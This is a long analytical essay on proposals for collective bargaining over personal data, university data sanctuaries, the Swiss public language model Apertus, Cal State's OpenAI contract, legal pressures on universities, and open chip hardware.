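This works only if Ann can't leave the group and sell alone. A group has to include nearly everyone whose data would reveal information about its members, or have a legal way to stop outside sales. A voluntary group is unlikely to be able to do either.

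Henderson and Prewitt's organisation, the RadicalxChange Foundation, is an American non-profit that promotes new democratic and economic institutions. Its proposed "data coalitions" would negotiate over their members' data, be democratically accountable to them and have a legal duty to act in their interest. In 2020 the foundation outlined a Data Freedom Act that would have required companies to deal with coalitions to get the best recent data.

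The 2023 report also describes a technical way to discourage members from selling alone. The coalition gives a member, Alice, a proof of the statement "either this record is genuine or I am Alice." Alice knows that she didn't make the proof, so she can believe the record. An outsider can't tell whether Alice made the proof herself, so Alice can leak the record but can't use the proof to show that it is genuine. The method helps less with a face or a genome, which the buyer may be able to check another way.

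Coalitions have achieved little so far. Henderson and Prewitt concede that, without government support, coalitions "have struggled to gain momentum". Data unions, which sell or bargain on behalf of members who pool their data, have had similar trouble. Driver's Seat, a cooperative for gig drivers, had an app that helped them analyse their hours and earnings. The app was free to drivers, and the cooperative sold their combined data to city governments, as Axios reported in *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). The Platform Co-op Directory now says the cooperative has ten members, is in a phase of "reflection and introspection", and faces finding funding as its main challenge.

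In a data trust, trustees manage data or rights over it for the people they represent. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three pilots that ended in March 2019. The pilots dealt with wildlife recordings, food waste, and energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. None of these closely resembles patients bargaining with an AI company. Involve (2019), a charity that studied how the pilots made decisions, found that each trust would need its own answers to basic questions about membership and accountability, which makes trusts hard to copy.

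A second British programme dealt more directly with personal data. In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative chose pilots that included one for the fishing town of Brixham, a study of children born in Scotland and a trust for doctors' records, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023). In August 2026 the announcement of those pilots was still the newest item in a University of Cambridge news listing on the subject, which is weak evidence that the work had slowed.

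The clearest success came from an ordinary trade union. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that union pressure won journalists at Le Monde 25% of the newspaper's revenue from AI deals. The journalists already had a common employer and a union that could put pressure on it. Patients of one health system or students at one university at least share an institution, so they may be easier to organise than internet users in general.

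Competition law is another obstacle, because sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel even when each is tiny and the buyer is enormous. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) say legal worries may be the most basic barrier and ask regulators for a "safe harbor" to protect such groups. Prewitt also co-wrote the RadicalxChange report, so the two documents aren't independent support for the idea. Vincent and his co-authors acknowledge that a strong enough group of sellers could become a harmful cartel.

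### What would a permission be worth?

A coalition that did make a deal would have to divide the money. One method is Data Shapley, which the computer scientists Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019. It adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara contribute data to a medical model. Ann's and Ben's records contain the same information, and Cara's contain something new. A model trained on Ann's data, Ben's or both is worth $60. A model trained on Cara's data alone is worth $30, and one trained on Cara's data plus Ann's, Ben's or both is worth $120. The method adds the three people one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each person with the value their data adds when they join. Each person's share is their average credit across all the orders.

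| Order | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Ann, Cara, Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Ben, Ann, Cara | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Cara, Ann, Ben | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Cara, Ben, Ann | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$35** | **$35** | **$50** |

If Ben had stayed out, Ann would have received $75. If 1,000 people had the same information as Ann, each would get about 6 cents. Individual payments tend to be small partly because many people's data overlaps heavily with others'.

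Data Shapley also ignores how much sellers value their privacy. Ben gets $35 even if he values his at $200, and if he refuses, he gets nothing while the model learns the same information from Ann. Participants can easily cheat the method. If Ann adds a fake participant with a copy of her data, her total rises from $35 to $45, and Ben's share falls to $22.50. Computing exact shares is also slow. Three people require seven versions of the model, but 30 require more than a billion, so researchers estimate the shares from a sample of the possible orders.

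Real prices suggest that most people would earn very little. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Divided among roughly 100 million daily users, that would be 60 cents each a year, but the users get nothing. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 public data deals, with disclosed payments of at least $677.3 million. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the data. Only one of those six came with a figure, $2,500, which matches an author's half of HarperCollins's offer per book.

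Running and checking a warrant also costs money, as OpenSAFELY's project fee shows, and nobody could negotiate separately with everyone in a large dataset when each person's share is 60 cents. A market in which individuals sell warrants one by one is therefore unlikely to work, but a market between institutions is more plausible. A university could charge enough to cover its reviews and spend any surplus on the clinic, which would probably do students more good than paying them a few cents each.

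People with rare knowledge have more bargaining power. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI companies, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million. Mercor pays these experts by the hour, so they earn money for new work, not for permission to use old records.

Buyers will also want to keep competitors out. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that data can lose value to a company once its rivals have it. Henderson and Prewitt suggest that a coalition with strong privacy concerns might grant only one licence at a time. This would use less of the privacy budget but give up much of the benefit of data that many people can use at once.

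### Checking data before paying for it

Isolarii says a market in warrants needs "an equitable framework for the validation and acquisition of data". Validation matters because a buyer can't judge data without examining it, but a buyer who has examined it can copy it and may no longer need to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. As a result, sellers of good data struggle to prove that it is better than anyone else's.

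Warrants could help with this, which may be the best commercial argument for them. The hospital in the asthma example could first buy a cheap warrant to learn what share of the clinic's visits had a recorded diagnosis. Jia and colleagues suggest that buyers of AI training data do something similar, testing samples on small models to estimate how much the full dataset would improve a large one. The hospital could check the data without receiving it, though each test would use some of the privacy budget.

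Showing that the records are true is harder. The clinic can digitally sign each record, which proves where it came from but not that the doctor wrote down the right diagnosis. People who upload their own data may invent it or submit it twice, as Ann could. Stopping them requires checking who they are, so a market designed for privacy would still need someone to inspect its sellers closely.

A buyer may also be unable to tell whether the seller has the right to sell. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets that found that over 70% lacked licence information. Where a licence was listed, it was wrong more than half the time.

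Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that grain was once hard to trade for similar reasons, until official grades let buyers rely on a standard instead of inspecting every load. A grade for data could cover its origin, completeness and legal status. It couldn't determine the data's value, because that depends on what the buyer wants to know and what data they already have.

### Who would read all the requests?

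People could receive too many requests if each use of their data needed separate permission, however respectful that sounds. If each of OpenSAFELY's 200-odd projects had needed a warrant from every patient, tens of millions of people would have received about 200 requests each from one research service. People already ignore much simpler notices. In 2008 the researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited.

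People who are tired of requests tend to accept or ignore them all. Their consent means little if they accept every request, and if they ignore every request, the research leaves them out and its results may not apply to people like them.

The obvious solution is to let people set rules in advance or choose someone to decide for them. A student might allow any non-commercial study that publishes only totals, refuse all insurers, and leave other requests to a student-run panel. This is practical, but the student wouldn't have agreed to each "particular thing". Most warrants would then be agreements between institutions under general rules, and the student's main protection would be the right to change the rules or replace the panel.

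### Can opacity be for sale?

Glissant, the poet whose right to opacity influenced the plan, set out the idea in "For Opacity", a short chapter of *Poetics of Relation* (1990). He argues that Western thought has made transparency a condition of acceptance. People are accepted only after being measured on a scale that allows comparison, which reduces them to what the scale can measure. He points out that the verb "to grasp" contains the movement of hands, and in Betsy Wing's translation he calls this a gesture of "enclosure if not appropriation". Isolarii also uses the words "enclosure" and "appropriation" to describe what technology companies have done with data.

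Glissant wasn't asking people to withdraw from each other. Solidarity, in his view, doesn't require one person to grasp another.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she developed at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), is easier to turn into rules. She argues that privacy means information flowing in a way that fits the setting it came from. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. For example, if a student tells a campus doctor in confidence about having panic attacks, the doctor would serve the purpose of medicine by telling a specialist, but not by telling the student's landlord the same information.

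A warrant could specify all five things, so it suits Nissenbaum's purposes well. But payment is only one condition under which information might be shared, and in some settings it is the wrong one. Most patients would object if a doctor sold their diagnosis to an employer, even if a warrant set out the terms precisely.

Glissant's idea is harder to reconcile with a market. The people who most need money will sell first, so opacity could become something richer people keep. Ben can also lose his opacity because of what Ann sells. And a program can rank people, without anyone reading their files, by how likely they are to fall ill or drop out. Encryption would keep the files secret, but the people in them would still be placed on the kind of scale Glissant objected to.

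The best reply is that a warrant lets people cooperate without making themselves transparent. In the asthma example, the hospital learns two totals, the inhaler may get better, and no student has to explain anything to a stranger. That is close to the solidarity Glissant described, and much closer than a system in which companies copy the files. The $4,000 mostly pays for a review, so it hardly puts a price on anyone's privacy. The reply is convincing for research that produces statistics about groups, but much weaker when the result is about one person or when people would lose something by refusing.

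Refusing can harm people even when it carries no formal penalty. Suppose 10 of 100 students have a condition that an insurer wants to avoid, and the insurer offers a discount to anyone who proves they don't have it. A zero-knowledge proof would let healthy students do so without revealing anything else. If 80 of the 90 healthy students accept, only 20 students remain, and half of them have the condition. The insurer can then infer that a student who gave no proof has a 50% chance of having the condition, up from 10% before the offer.

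Better cryptography makes this problem worse, because it makes such proofs easier and safer to give. The remedy is to ban some requests, whatever the price. In the US, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 already generally bars health insurers and employers from asking for people's genetic information or using it against them, though life insurers can still ask for it.

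## Could public universities look after the data?

Isolarii would give public universities much of the job of holding the records, approving requests and keeping the machines running. Its two main reasons are that much of the specialised knowledge AI models train on comes from universities, and that the public university is already a "hinge" between schools, libraries and research hospitals. The plan would make public universities the "anchor" of the new system and set up data sanctuaries there to protect records from outside demands.

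### Stanford and Silicon Valley

The plan's model of a powerful university is Stanford, which Isolarii credits with joining federal research, intellectual property, finance and recruitment into one "engine". Google is an example. In the mid-1990s the National Science Foundation was funding research on digital libraries at Stanford, where two graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed a way to rank web pages by the links between them. Stanford owned the patent, because a 1980 law lets universities keep inventions from federally funded research. It licensed the patent to the students' new company in return for shares, which it later sold for $336 million. Google's first employee was another Stanford doctoral student.

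Historians give Stanford less credit for the Valley as a whole. Margaret O'Mara's *The Code* (2019) puts more weight on Cold War military spending. Christophe Lécuyer's *Making Silicon Valley* (2006) starts in the 1930s, with local makers of radio tubes whose manufacturing skills helped the later chip firms. The Pentagon bought the early chip firms' new products at high prices. A public university that sold computations on its records would need a comparable customer, such as a health service or a research agency.

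Stanford is also a private university, and most of the profits went to private investors. New York City is trying to get more for the public from university research. *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* (Custer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the city awarded New York University, also private, $29.2 million towards a quantum laboratory in return for a share of revenue and a say in the project. The university is adding $255 million, so the city is supplying about a tenth of the money. The deal changes who profits from research but doesn't address control of the data.

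### How strong is the hinge?

Public universities have an older tradition to build on. From 1862 the federal government gave states land to fund colleges, and a 1914 law paid for local agents who took the colleges' research to farmers. Arizona State University's *Morrill Act 250* (2026) proposes renewing this tradition and lists rebuilding public trust among its priorities.

Universities' existing links to schools and libraries mostly don't involve shared records. GovTech's *UNC to Partner With Public Libraries for Statewide AI Study* (2026) reports that University of North Carolina researchers are working with public libraries across the state on AI literacy and local responses to AI. In schools, researchers still struggle to get good data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure*.

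Universities also have trouble with their own data. Christine Borgman and Amy Brand interviewed a dozen provosts, librarians and other officials in 2021 and found serious problems in how universities capture and use data, according to Campus Technology's *Study Finds Universities Slow to Integrate and Use Data in Strategic Decision-Making* (2023). The sample is small, but a university with these problems isn't ready to look after a school district's data.

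### Inside a secure data enclave

Some universities already run secure data enclaves, which are closed computing systems where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records but can't take them away. The University of Oklahoma's *Introducing Prometheus 42* (2025) describes one for material such as education records and survey answers that identify people. The enclave has no internet connection, provides statistical and machine learning software, and monitors what researchers do.

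The University of Michigan's ICPSR, a large archive of social science data, runs a virtual enclave that researchers elsewhere can use. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher describes the project, explains why it needs restricted records and gets a decision from an ethics board.
2. The researcher's own university signs a data use agreement, which makes it answerable for violations.
3. The researcher logs in to a virtual computer on the archive's system. The records appear on the screen, but software blocks downloading, emailing or copying them to another machine.
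4. The researcher runs the analysis there and asks to take out the results.
5. Archive staff check that the results couldn't identify anyone, then release them.

This arrangement already has much of what a computational warrant needs, including a stated purpose, a named user and a check on the output. But the researcher can read the records, and could memorise or photograph them. The archive also breaks the plan's main rule by both holding the data and running the computer. OpenSAFELY avoids the first problem by showing researchers only dummy records, and a university could adapt its enclave to do the same.

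An enclave suits statistics much better than AI training. Staff can check a table in a few minutes, but nobody can tell whether a model has memorised a patient's file by reading through its billions of weights.

### Books that anyone may read

Libraries can share material more freely when it doesn't need to be kept secret. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab (2024) launched the Institutional Data Initiative to help libraries and government agencies share their collections and improve AI tools. The initiative has had funding from Microsoft and OpenAI, and it started with nearly one million public domain books that Google had scanned years earlier for its book project. AI developers receive copies of the text, which is nearly the opposite of a warrant. This makes sense for old books, because their authors no longer have rights to protect and small developers gain material that Google already had.

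The same lab also tries to stop public data from disappearing. In February 2025 it released copies of more than 311,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. Dearborn and Chapman (2026), two fellows at the lab, write that people doing such work have been in "emergency mode". The two fellows are now researching longer-term ways to look after public data internationally. A data sanctuary could therefore keep some records away from officials and keep others available after officials delete them.

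### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland has gone further and built a language model, Apertus, with public money. It was developed by the two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 graphics processors, and published the weights, the code and instructions for rebuilding the training data.

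The team followed stricter data rules than most developers. In January 2025 it checked robots.txt, the file that holds a website's instructions to crawlers, for up to two million of the sites that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, the team deleted all its pages, including those collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The loss in quality may have been greater than the loss in volume, because *Consent in Crisis* found that the most important sources were the most likely to restrict access.

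To discourage memorisation, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the penalty calculation. The model never learned to predict those tokens, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing a passage. In tests, this largely prevented word-for-word copying, even of passages used 128 times in training.

These rules still require much less of a developer than the plan would. If a site had no robots.txt file, the team took that as permission to use its text. The privacy software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers but not names, so a signed post about someone's illness could remain in the data.

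Removal is also imperfect. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* promises to update its filters after deletion requests and to release new weights at least every six months, but the Initiative can't make users replace the old ones. Version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0, so filtering the new training text wouldn't cleanly remove what the model had already learned.

The first version did well in many languages but was weaker on general knowledge. The scores below are percentages for the models before their final training as assistants. MMLU consists of exam questions in English, and XCOPA tests everyday cause and effect in several languages.

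| Model | Training data published? | MMLU | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| OLMo2 32B | Yes | 71.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 75.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 83.3 | 68.2 |

An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap and can also process images and audio. But Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, still hadn't used Apertus in a client project. By September, people had downloaded the model more than four million times, and Apertus's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments. That month, the company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, which gave Apertus's researchers direct feedback from everyday use for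 the first time (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*).

The EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders as saying that Apertus isn't meant to compete with frontier models. Its best use so far may be in the canton of Ticino, which runs it in-house to translate official documents, including immigrants' personal papers. The canton therefore avoids both sending the papers to a commercial provider and the enormous overhead of encrypted computing. Whoever holds the data can run an open model themselves, as long as they can accept a weaker one.

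### Buying from OpenAI instead

California State University, the largest public four-year system in the United States, decided to buy AI from a private company. In February 2025 it announced that it would give more than 500,000 students and staff ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities (Fore and Suarez, *ChatGPT's biggest deployment yet*, 2025). The first contract cost $17 million for 18 months. In May 2026 the university renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, about 15% more per year than the first contract (Local News Matters, 2026).

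That works out at about $24 a year for each of its 470,000 students and 63,000 staff. About 47% had activated their accounts (Torres, 2026, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*), so the price per active account is closer to $52. The University of California, Davis pays $144 a year for each staff account, down from $240, according to its *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. Cal State got a much better price by buying for everyone. If public universities can bargain together over price, they might also be able to bargain over data.

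Cal State signed the first contract without competitive bids. NPR obtained an internal planning document from 2024 that described the partnership as a huge branding opportunity (*This big university system is embracing AI*, 2026). The university says it chose OpenAI because it was the cheapest way to serve so many people, and that its AI advisory committee unanimously recommended renewal. Faculty critics delivered a petition against the contract and pointed out that the university faced $144 million in budget cuts.

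Two Cal State professors defended the deal partly on privacy grounds, arguing that without it staff and students would use less secure products. But in a survey of more than 94,000 people in autumn 2025, 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, and of those only about a quarter used the university's version, while most used the free one. OpenAI says it doesn't train on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, but it still processes them on its own systems, so the university has to rely on a contract to control how OpenAI uses them.

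Cal State pays OpenAI about 13 times as much each year as the federal grant provides to the three universities developing PARAPET, the encrypted research service. Students can use an AI subscription immediately, while encrypted research infrastructure might take five years to build and would then still need a buyer.

### What a state body can refuse

"Sanctuary" originally meant a protected place. In American immigration policy, it came to mean that local police wouldn't hold people for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or let its agents into jails. The law professors Fatma Marouf and Huyen Pham argue that these refusals now achieve much less, because ICE can find people through driving records, benefits databases and commercial data brokers. Their forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Marouf & Pham on Data Sanctuaries* (2026), describes five kinds of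 rule that could make a state or city a "data sanctuary". A university might apply them like this:

| Rule | Possible use on a campus |
|---|---|
| Collect less data | Don't record immigration status unless a law requires it |
| Limit its purpose | Use clinic records for care, not discipline |
| Control access | Let only a few registry staff see home addresses |
| Regulate brokers | Forbid suppliers to resell student data |
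| Limit aggregation | Keep library, health and course records apart |

Collecting less data would leave researchers with less to study, and limits on aggregation would conflict with the plan's idea of the university as a hinge. Multiparty computation could ease the conflict over aggregation, because researchers could analyze the databases without combining them.

Lee (2026) writes in *Data Sanctuaries* that states and cities have resisted federal immigration enforcement less successfully than they did in President Trump's first term, and blames much of this on the federal government's growing use of data and AI. Their dependence on federal money is also part of the reason, but they depended on it in the first term too, so it can't fully explain the change.

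A state university has some constitutional protection. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government can't order state officials to carry out a federal programme. The university can therefore refuse to help ICE look for people. But the Court left open whether Congress can require states simply to provide information.

A subpoena is harder to resist. Many federal agencies can issue one without a judge. If the university refuses to comply, the agency can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court usually will if the request is reasonable and the records are relevant to a lawful investigation. A state privacy law may not protect the records. Oregon required a court order before police could see its database of prescriptions, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Drug Enforcement Administration could use its own subpoenas instead.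 ICE has also used subpoenas to get information from states and cities with sanctuary laws.

The federal government can also use funding to put pressure on universities. Under the Solomon Amendment, universities that keep out military recruiters or withhold students' contact details from them can lose much of their federal funding. The Supreme Court upheld the rule on recruiter access in 2006. But Congress has to make such conditions clear and relevant to the spending, and the Court ruled in 2012 that threatening a state's entire Medicaid budget was coercive.

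In 2025 the administration pressured universities before courts could decide what was legal. It cut $400 million in grants and contracts from Columbia and froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard, according to Stanford Law School's *An Agenda for America's Universities to Serve the Public Interest* (2025). A judge ruled against the Harvard freeze that September, but Columbia had already settled in July, agreeing to give the government detailed admissions data.

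### Berkeley's 160 names

That year a public university, the University of California, Berkeley, also gave the Department of Education documents naming about 160 students, faculty and staff. The department was investigating how Berkeley had handled complaints of antisemitism. Berkeley told the people named only afterwards, and said it had a legal duty to cooperate. In *Report on Secure Computing Standards and Academic Freedom*, Brown, Brown and colleagues (2025), faculty at the University of Colorado Boulder, object that Berkeley neither vetted the allegations nor told the people named what the allegations were. The federal government was also seeking more than $1 billion from UCLA, another University of California campus.

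Berkeley's case shows why it matters that a public university is part of the state. In *The Structural Law of Data*, the law professor Bridget Fahey and Raul Castro Fernandez, the computer scientist who worked on the data escrow for phones, call data an "instrument of power", like money or weapons. They argue that the Constitution has detailed controls on how the federal government spends money, but that officials can collect and share data under much looser rules. Privacy rights alone don't solve this, because the public also needs a say in which officials hold data and what they do with it.

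An executive order from March 2025 directed agencies to give the president's designees access to all unclassified agency records. It also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal funding, which could include programmes at public universities. Fahey and Castro Fernandez suggest keeping accounts of government data, much as governments do for money, and using technology that controls how the data moves. Without such controls, Isolarii's proposal could take records away from companies but make those records easier for the government to reach.

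Some research records already have strong legal protection. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health has automatically issued certificates of confidentiality for research it funds that uses sensitive, identifiable information. With few exceptions, researchers covered by a certificate may not disclose that information in legal proceedings without the person's consent, even under subpoena. Courts can also protect research material. Brown and colleagues recall a 1998 case in which an appeals court refused to let Microsoft see two professors' research for a book about its rival Netscape. Neither protection generally covers a university's ordinary student and patient files, but a law extending the certificates to data sanctuaries would protect the sanctuaries' data better than a university's promise to resist demands for it.

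### If the university can't read the data

Encryption can limit what investigators obtain with a subpoena. In 2016 a federal grand jury subpoenaed user records from the makers of Signal, who could provide only the dates when an account was created and last connected. If a university stored encrypted genomes but not the key, it could give investigators only scrambled data, at least until someone broke the encryption.

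But somebody has to hold the decryption key, and investigators can subpoena them too. Five universities could split the key so that any three could decrypt the data together, but federal courts could order any of them to cooperate. Giving shares of the key to foreign universities would make it harder for courts to force decryption, but it would also let those universities block American research.

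Running programs on the encrypted data creates another risk. If a university can't read its records but can approve a program and release the answer, investigators might ask a court to make it run a program that lists every student from a particular country. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way in, so the case didn't settle the limits of such orders. Apple argued that the work would be an unreasonable burden, but that argument would be weaker for a university that ran similar programs for customers every day. A safer system would be able to release only totals with noise added, so that nobody could get a list of individuals from it.

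Encryption would have done little to protect the people at Berkeley, because staff have to read complaints to deal with them, just as doctors have to read medical notes. Encryption can protect the copies a university keeps for research, but the readable originals would still be on campus.

### Money, security and the temptation to sell

Universities can also weaken privacy while trying to improve security. At Boulder, Brown and faculty colleagues object to a policy requiring security software that records the websites staff visit, the files they open and the programs they run. They say the software sends these records to outside companies, whose terms allow them to answer government requests without telling the university. A data sanctuary would need a security team that could detect intruders without giving suppliers a detailed record of its researchers' work. Such a team would be expensive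 for universities already facing budget cuts.

Universities may want to sell data for the same reason. A task force at the University of Illinois System states that the trustees own institutional data, and that the system should govern and "leverage" it to benefit stakeholders. This differs sharply from the plan's view that people keep their own data, though it doesn't mean Illinois plans to sell student records. In 2024 a company advertised student papers and recordings from the University of Michigan as AI training data for $25,000. Michigan said the advertisement was inaccurate and told the company to stop. The students had agreed to take part in research years earlier, before anyone could have asked them about language models.

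The best reply to these worries is that librarians have long treated reading as private. WNYLRC, a library council in western New York, provides a notice telling college library staff to send any law enforcement request for user information to campus security or a lawyer. In 2019 Stanford's library and 11 others publicly objected to database companies collecting readers' personal data without specific consent (Karampelas, 2019, *Stanford Libraries join peer academic libraries in releasing a statement*). Librarians would therefore be good candidates to run a data sanctuary. But many libraries protect readers by deleting loan records once books are returned, and a university that earned money from computations would have a reason to keep everything.

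## Could chips be open and data centres cooperatively owned?

A university could keep its records, run only the programs it had agreed to, and still depend on whoever made the chips and owned the data centre. The last two parts of the plan, "Open silicon" and "Cooperative infrastructure and affordability", concern this dependence. Isolarii argues in the introduction that Silicon Valley has shifted back from software to hardware, and asks "under what conditions can intelligence become common infrastructure". Engineers have made a mostly open chip, and a few groups run small computing cooperatives. Neither comes close to the hardware behind a leading AI model, but much of the plan wouldn't need that hardware.

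### The layers of a chip

A chip can be open in some respects and closed in others.

| Layer | What it is | Open example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The basic commands software can give the processor | RISC-V |
| Design | Code describing the circuits that carry out the commands | VexRiscv |
| Design tools | Software that turns the code into a layout | Yosys, OpenROAD |
| Process data | A factory's rules for manufacturing a layout | SkyWater's 130-nanometre process |
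| Finished chip | The silicon, if the buyer can inspect it | Baochip-1x |

RISC-V is an instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010, and anyone may build a processor that uses it without paying for a licence. Most phones use instruction sets from Arm, which charges for them and restricts what each type of processor may include. In Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang writes that Arm left the memory management unit out of its cheap processors to protect the price of its expensive ones. This unit keeps each program in its own region of memory, so that one app can't read another's secrets. Huang used RISC-V, so he could add one to his chip.

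The design tools are fairly open too. Yosys turns a designer's code into a list of logic gates and their connections. OpenROAD then places each gate and draws the wires, producing a layout, which is a file of shapes on numbered layers. Both tools are free, while commercial ones can cost more than $1 million per user.

A chip layout means little without the factory's process design kit, which contains the manufacturing rules, models of the transistors and the meaning of each layer. In *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, Van Driel and Post solved a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, working out what a chip did from its layout. The component names showed that the chip was for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. Because SkyWater's documentation is public, they could look up which shapes were metal and which formed transistors.

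Most factories keep their kits secret because competitors could learn a lot from them about how the factories make transistors. NLnet's *How Public Investment Has Grown Open Silicon* describes a dinner in Paris in 2019 at which an engineer showed two others an American factory's kit on a laptop. Until then, nobody outside a factory's customers could see one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The European Union has since helped pay for a small group of open chip projects.

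Public kits still go down only to 130 nanometres. The number is now mostly a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. *Trust Everything* puts this roughly 20 years behind closed hardware and says the resulting chips are mainly used for education. An old process is good enough for a microcontroller, a small processor like those found in washing machines. The talk *elemrv open source risc v microcontroller* presents a microcontroller family that is open from the design files to the factory-ready layout. An AI accelerator made on the same process would be far too slow and use far too much power. Only a few companies, led by TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, and they have little reason to publish their methods.

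### Looking inside the finished chip

Even when a chip's layout is open, the buyer has to trust that the factory followed it and that nobody swapped the chip on the way. Huang proposes that owners check by photographing the chip inside the finished device under infrared light and comparing the picture with the published design. Bunnie Studios explains that this works because silicon is transparent to infrared, which a slightly modified digital camera can detect.

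Bunnie Studios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) lists changes this could catch, including extra circuits for sending data out and an added block of memory for recording it. Even a basic home set-up would reveal a memory block, which is very large compared with the detail in such a picture. The post also raises the harder problem of finding a few extra bytes hidden among other circuits.

Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* overstates what the method can do when it promises buyers a view of "the actual transistors". Infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, so the camera blurs together anything much smaller and shows only the pattern that many transistors make together. Checking a chip this way also requires a published design to compare with the image, and the makers of leading AI accelerators don't publish theirs.

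### A $9.50 chip and a $35,000 one

The Baochip-1x grew out of work Huang did with the whistleblower Edward Snowden on whether people can trust their hardware under state surveillance. TSMC makes it on a 22-nanometre process, which is much newer than any process with a public kit. Huang could afford this only because he "hitchhiked" on a security chip that a company called Crossbar was already paying for. Crossbar let him put his own processor in some unused space. The factory makes one design, and switching off different parts yields two products.

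Everything in the Baochip-1x that computes on data is open to inspection. The closed parts include the USB connection, the voltage regulators and the internal network that carries data between components. Huang calls them "wires", because whatever goes in should come out unchanged, but admits he can't rule out a back door in them.

Nvidia began selling the B200 in 2024 and has since announced a faster generation. The price below is the range its chief executive gave in 2024.

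| | Baochip-1x | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 22 nanometres | About 4 nanometres |
| Working memory | 2 megabytes | Up to 192 gigabytes |
| Speed | One main core at 350 MHz, at most 350 million instructions a second | About 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second |
| Price | $9.50, including the board | $30,000–40,000 |
| Design | Mostly open | Closed |

Llama-3-8B, the small language model in the encryption tests, needs about 8 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. Holding it in Baochips' working memory would take about 3,800 chips and cost $36,000. For the same money, a university could buy one B200, which could hold the model 20 times over and, unlike the Baochips, run it.

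Huang designed the chip to guard secrets, and open silicon could help the plan soonest in that role. A hospital could keep its decryption keys on such a chip. Open circuits could also go inside closed processors. *Trust Everything* describes chips whose design code is public but whose layout stays secret, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Caliptra is a block for data-centre chips that helps to prove which software a machine is running, developed jointly by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Outsiders can check that block even if the rest of the processor is closed. Patients' records would still pass through the closed part, though, and someone with physical access could attack the memory.

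Publishing a design helps people find its flaws. When Huang announced the chip, a reader looked through the code and noticed that Crossbar's encryption circuit seemed to use a form of protection that researchers had broken in 2005. Huang, who hadn't worked on that circuit, replied that the reader could well be right. Crossbar later published a response.

Security certifiers can penalise this openness. According to Huang, a chip scores worse if published code makes a flaw easier to find, and banks and governments buy certified chips. A university hospital might have the same purchasing rules. Supply is also limited. The crowdfunding campaign raised $37,038, and Crowd Supply won't take more orders until it confirms another production run. Huang estimates that fully open chips could take more than a decade to compete on price.

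### Buterin's money

Buterin, whom the plan credits, has become one of the main private backers of hardware that its owners can check. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $45 million, for open-source and privacy technology, including hardware. Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Puts $45M Into Open Source Privacy* says he will spend it over several years. At the November 26 price of $1,699 per ether, the same amount was worth about $28 million.

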